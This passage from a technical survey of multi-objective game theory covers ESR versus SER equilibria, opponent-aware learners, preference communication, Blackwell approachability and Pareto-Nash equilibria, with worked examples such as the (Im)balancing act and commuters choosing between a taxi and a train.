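The first vector in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's. Player 1 wants to match player 2's action, and player 2 wants to avoid a match. With scalar payoffs, both would randomise to be unpredictable. Here, randomising averages a payoff on one objective with a payoff on the other. A player who likes extremes always finds that average worse than the better of the two actions, so only pure strategies could form an equilibrium. But in every cell one player wants to switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

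### Different criteria, different equilibria

Even if a game has equilibria under both criteria, it may have none in common. In another example by Ropke and colleagues, both players receive (1, 0) if they play A, (0, 1) if they play different actions and (-10, 0) if they play B. Both have the utility function

$$u(\mathbf{p}) = 0.1\,p_1 + \max(0, p_1)\,\max(0, p_2).$$

Under ESR, (A, A) is worth 0.1 to both players, different actions are worth 0 and (B, B) is worth -1. A is always the better action, so (A, A) is the only equilibrium. Under SER, (A, A) is not an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent plays A can do better by playing A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. The average payoff is then (0.55, 0.45), which is worth 0.3025 to both players. The opponent's best reply is still A, so this is an equilibrium, as is the same pair of strategies with the roles reversed.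 An engineer who applied the utility functions to the payoff table and solved the resulting ordinary game would find (A, A), which is worth only about a third as much to both players as these SER equilibria.

Pure-strategy equilibria carry over more easily between the two criteria. With fixed payoffs and no randomisation, both criteria give the same utility, so every pure equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR. The converse holds if all utility functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never better than the better of the two. Ropke and colleagues use this result in an algorithm that applies the utility functions to every cell and then lists the pure equilibria of the resulting single-objective game. Extra objectives add work only to the first step.

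Players in the same game may also use different criteria. In a shared gym with one treadmill and one set of weights, a casual visitor cares about each workout, while an athlete cares about the average balance of a training programme. The visitor always runs. The athlete gets [cardio, strength] payoffs of (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting. If utility is the product of the two payoffs, each activity is worth 4, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25. Analysing both people under ESR would instead suggest that the athlete should only run or only lift.

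Mixing the criteria in the (Im)balancing act shows which player causes the trouble.

| | Player 2 uses ESR | Player 2 uses SER |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses ESR** | Equilibrium, worth 10 and 3 | Equilibrium, worth 10 and 4 |
| **Player 1 uses SER** | No equilibrium | No equilibrium |

In both equilibria, player 1 plays L and R with equal probability and player 2 plays M. If player 1 cares about the outcome of each play and player 2 cares about the average outcome, this suits both of them, because every outcome is lopsided but the average is balanced. If player 1 cares about the average, no equilibrium exists, whichever criterion player 2 uses.

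### Predicting how the opponent will learn

The learners in the first experiments treated each other as part of the environment. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when learners model each other instead. They replaced the numerical search with an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy in small steps to raise the utility of the policy's average payoff vector. A second algorithm, ACOM, also estimates the opponent's policy by counting the opponent's actions over 100 plays and stores a payoff vector for each pair of actions.

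Two more algorithms, ACOLAM and LOLAM, predict how the opponent's policy will change next. With scalar payoffs, a learner that knew the opponent's payoffs could calculate this change. With vector payoffs, the change depends on the opponent's utility function, which is private. The learner therefore fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn a smooth function from few examples, to past changes in its estimate of the opponent's policy. The model uses both players' current policies to predict the opponent's next step. The learner then improves its own policy as if the opponent had already taken that step.

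Opponent modelling helped in games with two equilibria where each player preferred a different one. When one player used ACOM and the other used the plain actor-critic, the outcome shifted towards the equilibrium that the ACOM player preferred. In the (Im)balancing act, the plain actor-critic and ACOM mostly ended at payoffs of (2, 2), to player 2's advantage. When both players used LOLAM, player 1 instead learned to mix L and R about equally and player 2 learned to play M, without any outside signal.

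Rădulescu and colleagues describe this as an approximate correlated equilibrium and a hopeful sign for games without Nash equilibria. Under SER, though, player 1 gets only 8 from it and could get 10 by switching to L before player 2 reacted. LOLAM may not switch because it accounts for that reaction, and player 1 gains nothing by switching if player 2 will restore the balance anyway. The evidence comes from 30 trials per setting in very small games, and the result depends on the opponent's algorithm. When player 1 used ACOLAM against LOLAM, player 1 quickly settled on L or R, and player 2 learned to play the opposite.

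### Announcing a choice before playing

Players could also tell each other what they intend to do. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) had two players take turns as leader. In one version, the leader commits to an action and announces it before the follower chooses. Under the cooperative protocol, each player uses a single policy for both roles and, when following, adjusts it in response to the announcement. Under the self-interested protocol, each player learns one policy for leading and a separate reply to every possible announcement.

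They tested five games, with 100 trials of 5,000 plays each. They first had to adjust two games from earlier work, whose pure equilibria were only approximate. At an outcome of (4, 1), for example, player 2 could raise its utility from 4 to about 4.08 by playing another action one sixth of the time. As with the recommendations, this profitable mixture had been missed because only single actions were checked.

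In games with equilibria, cooperative announcements made learning moderately faster. In the (Im)balancing act, these announcements reduced the early swings in utility, and the players still mostly ended at (L, R) and (R, L). Self-interested players varied more from trial to trial, but their average utilities stayed fairly stable. When player 2 follows, it can answer L with R, M with M and R with L, which always gives a payoff of (2, 2).

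In a further experiment, the players could choose whether to make announcements. With the self-interested protocol, in games without an equilibrium, player 1 drifted towards announcing about 80% of the time and player 2 towards about 20%. Ropke and colleagues suggest that player 1 benefits early on from player 2's poor replies. Player 2 already gets its best payoff without announcing, so an announcement can only lower that payoff.

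The self-interested protocol also led to a compromise that a single fixed strategy can't achieve. In a game with equilibria at (4, 1) and (3, 2), each leader learned to announce the one it preferred, so the players alternated between them. The first equilibrium is worth 17 to one player and 4 to the other, and the second is worth 13 and 6. Alternating gives an average of (3.5, 1.5), which is worth 14.5 and 5.25. This is a cyclic Nash equilibrium, a repeating sequence of strategies that neither player gains by leaving. Such a cycle can be much better for both players than repeating one outcome. Suppose both players' utility is the product of the two rewards, and they receive (10, 2) if both play A, (2, 10) if both play B, and nothing otherwise. Always playing A is worth 20 to each, while alternating together averages (6, 6), which is worth 36 to each.

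Allowing cycles does not give the (Im)balancing act an equilibrium, however. Both players still evaluate the same average vector. Against any fixed cycle, player 1 can get 10 by always playing L or always playing R, and player 2 can get 4. An equilibrium would therefore again require a total of 18.

### Games with many steps

The results so far are for single-step games. In their analysis of the (Im)balancing act, Rădulescu and colleagues noted that little was known about equilibria in multi-objective games with many steps. Ropke and colleagues wrote in their work on communication that it was unclear when such equilibria exist.

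The one-step theorems also cover some multi-step games. If a game has a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, each player has a finite list of complete plans, and choosing a plan at the start can be treated as a single action. If players can randomize over plans, an equilibrium therefore exists under SER when utilities are continuous and quasiconcave, and under ESR for any utility functions, by Nash's theorem. These arguments don't provide a practical way to find an equilibrium, because the list of plans is usually far too long to search.

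Repeating the (Im)balancing act can also create an equilibrium if the players may react to past payoffs. Suppose both care about their average payoff vector over a very long series of plays. Player 2 can track the average second entry so far and play L if it is above 2, R if it is below 2 and M if it is exactly 2. Playing L makes the next second entry at most 2, and playing R makes it at least 2, so the running total of second entries stays within 2 of twice the number of plays. After 100 plays, each entry of the average is within 0.02 of 2, whatever player 1 has done.

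Player 2 then gets 4 in the long run, the most it can get, and player 1 gets 8 whatever it tries. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium, although the game played once has none. Player 2's strategy needs a running total of past payoffs, much like the memory that players need in Ingenious, but the learners in these experiments kept no such total.

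## Vector games in which no utility function is known

In the repeated (Im)balancing act, player 2 can keep the average payoff vector near (2, 2) whatever player 1 does. The strategy uses only a target for the average, not player 2's utility function. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) asked when a player can steer an average payoff vector into a target set, even against an opponent who tries to prevent it.

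### Steering the average into a target set

In a zero-sum game with one objective, von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that a player has a fixed mixed strategy that guarantees as much as the player could guarantee by knowing the opponent's mixed strategy in advance. With vector payoffs, a player with that knowledge can sometimes guarantee more than any fixed strategy does. If player 2 knew how many units player 1 moves on average, it could always reply so that together they move 2 on average. No fixed strategy for player 2 guarantees this. For example, if player 2 always plays M, player 1 can play L and keep the payoff at (3, 1).

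Blackwell showed that repeating the game makes up for this. A target set is approachable if the player can use past play to choose actions so that the distance from the average payoff vector to the set falls to zero, whatever the opponent does. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give two equivalent conditions for a target set that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its points):

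- For every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected payoff vector lies in the target set.
- For every half-space that contains the target set, the player has one mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff vector in that half-space, whatever the opponent does.

A half-space is the set of vectors $\mathbf{v}$ with $\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{v} \geq c$, for some direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and number $c$. Staying in it means getting at least $c$ in a game with the scalar payoff $\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{v}$. The entries of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ therefore again act as linear weights on the objectives, but they change during play and don't describe what the player wants.

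Suppose player 2's target is (2, 2), and the average after 10 plays is (2.4, 1.6). The second entry is too low, so player 2 plays R, which always gives at least 2 in that entry. After 11 plays, the second entries add up to between 18 and 20, so their average is between 1.64 and 1.82, which is closer to 2. A target of at least 3 in both entries isn't approachable, because they always add up to 4.

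The general strategy finds the target point nearest to the current average and plays to stay on the target's side of a boundary through that point. *Approachability in Two-Player Games*, a set of online notes, gives a short proof that this works. Let $d_t$ be the distance to the target set after $t$ plays, and scale the game so that all payoffs and targets are within 1 of the origin. The next payoff lies on the target's side of the boundary, which leads to

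$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \leq t^2 d_t^2 + 4, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d_t \leq \frac{2}{\sqrt{t}} .$$

The distance is at most 0.2 after 100 plays and 0.02 after 10,000.

Abernethy and colleagues also proved that one can efficiently convert an approachability algorithm into a no-regret algorithm, and vice versa. A no-regret learner does nearly as well on average as the best single decision in hindsight. If the payoff vector has one entry for each alternative action, equal to how much better that action would have done, then avoiding regret means steering the average vector toward the region where no entry is positive. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) proves a similar result for gradient equilibrium, in which the average gradient of a learner's losses tends to zero.

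### Approachability in games with many steps

Blackwell's theorem covers games with one step per play. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, extended it to games with several states and steps, where the agent must also learn how the environment responds to actions. Their algorithm, MOMA (unrelated to MOMA-AC), repeats three steps:

1. Find the target point nearest to the average return vector so far, and use the direction towards it as weights.
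2. Apply these weights to the reward vectors and compute the policy that does best against the worst possible opponent. The calculation uses estimated transition probabilities and a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried.
3. Play one episode, then update the estimates and the average.

Unlike the weights of a linear user, these can be negative, for instance when the target limits how high an objective may go.

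Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ and $B$ the numbers of actions of the agent and its opponent, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $d$ the number of objectives. With high probability, the distance between the average return and the target set after $K$ episodes is at most

$$\delta + O\Big(\sqrt{\min\{d, S\}\, d\, H^4 S A B\, \iota / K}\,\Big),$$

where $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. The term $\delta$ is zero if the target is approachable. Otherwise it measures how much the target would have to expand to become approachable. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\delta$ in advance. In the (Im)balancing act, a target of at least 3 on both objectives has $\delta = \sqrt{2}$, the distance from (2, 2) to (3, 3), so the average would still approach (2, 2).

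With two objectives, 20 states, five actions per player and ten steps, the guarantee requires about 20 million episodes to bring the error down to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case figure, and learning may be much faster in practice. The bound is tighter without an opponent, where it matches the lower bound up to logarithms and a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Yu, Tian and colleagues left the $\sqrt{d}$ gap open.

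The guarantee also concerns only the average over episodes, so it doesn't help users who care about each run (ESR).

Later theoretical work has other goals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), which cites MOMA, studies a single agent. Lin and colleagues study several agents, but they look for stable joint policies rather than a guarantee for one agent.

### Shapley's equilibrium points

Approachability concerns what one player can secure. Predicting which strategies several players will settle on requires a definition of equilibrium, which is harder to give if nobody knows their utilities. *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) traces this problem to military planning. Rigby's group had modelled a battle in which one side moved its forces and the other tried to stop them. Each pair of strategies led to a delay and to losses, and the group tried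 but failed to estimate how many losses a given delay was worth. The analysts solved the game for several arbitrary weightings of delay and losses, found this unsatisfactory and took the problem to Lloyd Shapley.

*Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (Shapley, 1956) defines two kinds of equilibrium for games in which two players receive opposite payoff vectors. At a strong equilibrium point, neither player can get a payoff vector that Pareto-dominates their current one by changing only their own strategy. At a weak equilibrium point, neither can get a vector that is better on every objective this way. Shapley proved that the strong points are exactly the Nash equilibria of the scalar games formed by taking a weighted sum of each player's objectives, with strictly positive weights. The same result holds for the weak points if some weights are allowed to be zero.

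The two players may weight the objectives differently. Suppose player 1 gains (3, 1) and player 2 loses the same amounts. If player 1's weights are (0.9, 0.1) and player 2's are (0.1, 0.9), player 1 gains 2.8 and player 2 loses only 1.2. The weighted game is therefore no longer zero-sum, which makes it much harder to solve.

The set of equilibria can be large because each player's weights are free. With $d$ objectives, a weight vector has $d-1$ free entries, so two players have $2(d-1)$ in total. Rigby argued against expecting a unique solution, since a vector payoff means that some question needed to build the model is still unanswered.

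### The Pareto-Nash equilibrium

The Pareto-Nash equilibrium applies Shapley's strong version to any number of agents with individual rewards. A joint policy $\pi$ is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no agent $i$ has an alternative policy $\pi_i'$ with

$$\mathbf{V}_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})} \succ_P \mathbf{V}_i^{\pi},$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ contains the other agents' policies.

For the two commuters, every outcome is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. For X, the taxi costs more than the train but takes less time, whatever Y does, so neither choice dominates the other. The table shows which weights on cost make each outcome an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

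| Outcome | X's weight on cost | Y's weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the taxi | At most 4/5 | At most 4/5 |
| Both take the train | At least 4/7 | At least 4/7 |
| X takes the taxi, Y the train | At most 4/7 | At least 4/5 |
| X takes the train, Y the taxi | At least 4/5 | At most 4/7 |

All mixed strategies are Pareto-Nash equilibria too, so here the concept rules out nothing.

Lin and colleagues proved that the link with linear weights also holds in games with finitely many states, actions and steps. The easy direction is that, for any strictly positive weights, a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a deviation to a dominating vector would raise the agent's weighted value. The weighted game always has a Nash equilibrium, so a Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists.

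For the other direction, when the other agents' policies are fixed, the value vectors that one agent can reach form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, because the agent may randomise. Every undominated point of a polytope maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. This can fail on a curved shape. For example, in a quarter disc with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (1, 0) is undominated but maximises a weighted sum only if the second weight is zero.

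This is consistent with the mining company example, where no weighting selects the mixed site, because a coin toss between the other two sites dominates the mixed site on average.

Pareto-Nash equilibria are also useful for some nonlinear utilities. If users judge by average payoffs (SER) and their utilities strictly increase with every objective, any Nash equilibrium is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, since a deviation to a dominating vector would raise utility. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, however. In the (Im)balancing act, every joint strategy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium because the entries of each payoff vector add up to 4, but the game has no Nash equilibrium under the two players' actual utilities.

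Lin and colleagues criticize utility-based solutions because a user who applies the utility function before averaging may choose a dominated policy. In their example, the user's utility is $\sqrt{v_1} + \sqrt{v_2}$, and the options are (0.4, 0.4), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The user picks the first, although a coin toss between the other two averages (0.5, 0.5). This is a mistake only if the user cares about averages rather than each run.

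### MOMAland's two definitions

The paper that introduced MOMAland defines the Pareto-Nash equilibrium in two ways that don't agree. Felten and colleagues' verbal definition requires each player's value vector to be on the Pareto front for fixed opponents' policies. Their formal definition instead compares joint policies. One joint policy dominates another if every agent's vector is at least as good and at least one agent's vector is better in the Pareto sense. The Pareto-Nash set contains all undominated joint policies.

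A prisoner's dilemma with a constant second objective shows the difference. The first vector in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (3, 1); (3, 1) | (0, 1); (5, 1) |
| **Player 1 defects** | (5, 1); (0, 1) | (1, 1); (1, 1) |

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium under the verbal definition, because defecting gives a reward vector that dominates the one from cooperating, whatever the other player does. The formal definition excludes mutual defection because both players get more from mutual cooperation, so the two definitions have no solution in common in this game. The formal definition includes the other three outcomes, even though at least one player would gain by switching in each of them.

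The formal definition describes group efficiency, which suits agents that can make binding agreements. With a team reward, it reduces to the usual Pareto set, as Felten and colleagues intend. The verbal definition describes stability, which matches the work of Shapley and of Lin and colleagues. A researcher who tests an algorithm against the formal definition could therefore reject a correct equilibrium or accept a joint policy that agents would abandon.

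### Learning the game before knowing the weights

Felten and colleagues knew of few methods for finding a Pareto-Nash set. A single equilibrium is easier to find, because any solver for ordinary games will return one once the rewards are combined using strictly positive linear weights. Still, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, even in one-step games, which is strong evidence that no fast general method exists. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, but Shapley's analysis showed that a zero-sum vector game usually stops being zero-sum when the players' weights differ.

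Lin and colleagues therefore assume an exact equilibrium solver and ask how many episodes the agents need to learn an unknown game. If the weights are known, their algorithm computes optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each agent's value in every episode. The difference between these estimates is an upper bound on how much any agent could gain by deviating, and the algorithm returns the policy with the lowest bound.

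If the weights are unknown, the algorithm has two phases. In the first, all agents receive the same artificial reward for visiting states and trying joint actions whose effects are still uncertain. A central learner picks the joint action expected to reveal the most, since agents choosing separately could settle on an equilibrium in which they explore little. In the second phase, the algorithm can compute an equilibrium of the learned game for any set of weight vectors without collecting more data.

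Both algorithms need about

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, to ensure that no agent can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. Here $A$ is the number of joint actions, so each additional agent with five actions multiplies the requirement by five. The two-phase guarantee holds for all weights at once. This works because the weights sum to one: if every estimated reward entry is within 0.01 of the truth, so is every weighted average of the entries.

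Lin and colleagues also measure how far a joint policy is from a weak equilibrium, the version in which no agent can improve on every objective at once. For each agent and deviation, they take the smallest gain across objectives:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_i\, \max_{\pi_i'}\, \min_j \Big(V_{i,j}^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})} - V_{i,j}^{\pi}\Big).$$

If the game is known, the gap can be calculated with one linear program per agent. But a gap of zero is weak evidence of stability. If an agent could gain 100 on one objective without changing the other, the smallest gain would still be zero. The guarantee for specific weights is more useful to agents who eventually learn what they want.

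### What the experiments tested

Lin and colleagues ran a simplified version of the two-phase method in four tasks, each with two agents and two objectives. In one task, two predators can catch hares near their starting point or a far more valuable stag in a distant den, and each predator is penalized for its own movement. The table compares exploration directed at rarely tried actions with random exploration, over ten seeds and 60 random sets of weights per seed. "Gain" is the largest improvement that a search found either agent could make by deviating, so the true figure may be higher.

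| Task | Gain, directed | Utility, directed | Gain, random | Utility, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 10.5 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 3.4 |
| Traffic signals | 7.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 7.7 |
| Collecting resources | 3.1 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 77.9 | 18.8 | 61.8 |

Directed exploration was clearly better in every task, but Lin and colleagues had designed the tasks to be hard to explore. Random actions found the stag in only 0.06% of episodes. When the team moved the den close to the start and made similar changes to the other tasks, the advantage disappeared.

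The experiments also don't test the theoretical guarantee, because the agents learned separately by trial and error after exploring, whereas the algorithm in the theorem computes an equilibrium. In the hunting task, the separate learners sometimes settled into a pattern where only one of them hunted, whatever their weights. With a remaining gain of 10.5 and an average utility of 19.2, the agents were far from equilibrium. The results therefore support exploring before the weights are known, but give little evidence about how well the full algorithm would perform.

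### Choosing from a set of equilibria

A user with a coverage set for one team can pick a policy and run it, but an agent can't pick an equilibrium in the same way because the other agents may prefer a different one. Suppose two agents both receive (10, 2) if both play A, (2, 10) if both play B, and (0, 0) if they play different actions. Agent 1 has weights of (0.8, 0.2) and agent 2 has weights of (0.2, 0.8). Agent 1 values the A equilibrium at 8.4 and the B equilibrium at 3.6, while agent 2 values them at 3.6 and 8.4. If each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B, and both receive (0, 0).

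The agents therefore need a way to agree. A shared coin toss gives each of them 6 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Letting one agent announce its action first also avoids a mismatch, but favours that agent. A regulator could recommend an equilibrium, but would need to know which weights support it. For example, telling X to take the taxi and Y to take the train won't work if both commuters weight cost and time equally, because Y would rather share the taxi.

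A large set can still be useful before anyone knows the exact weights. Rigby thought it would have made the military analysts' questions more precise and let them discard some pairs of strategies. The commuters likewise only need to know whether their weights lie above or below 4/7 and 4/5, not the precise value they place on time.

An agent is sometimes a group whose members disagree about how to weight the objectives. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* extends Shapley's equilibrium to general games and relates it to an equilibrium in which factions within each player bargain. The possible weights could represent different balances of power within an organisation, and the set of equilibria would show how an internal dispute might affect the organisation's competitors.

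A user who can name an acceptable target may not need to choose an equilibrium. For example, if X tosses a coin each day to choose between the taxi and the train, X's average cost stays below 15 and average time stays at 20 whatever Y does, because Y can affect X only by sharing the taxi, which lowers X's cost. X doesn't need to know Y's weights, but gives up the benefits of coordination. If both always shared a taxi, X's average cost and average time would each be 10.
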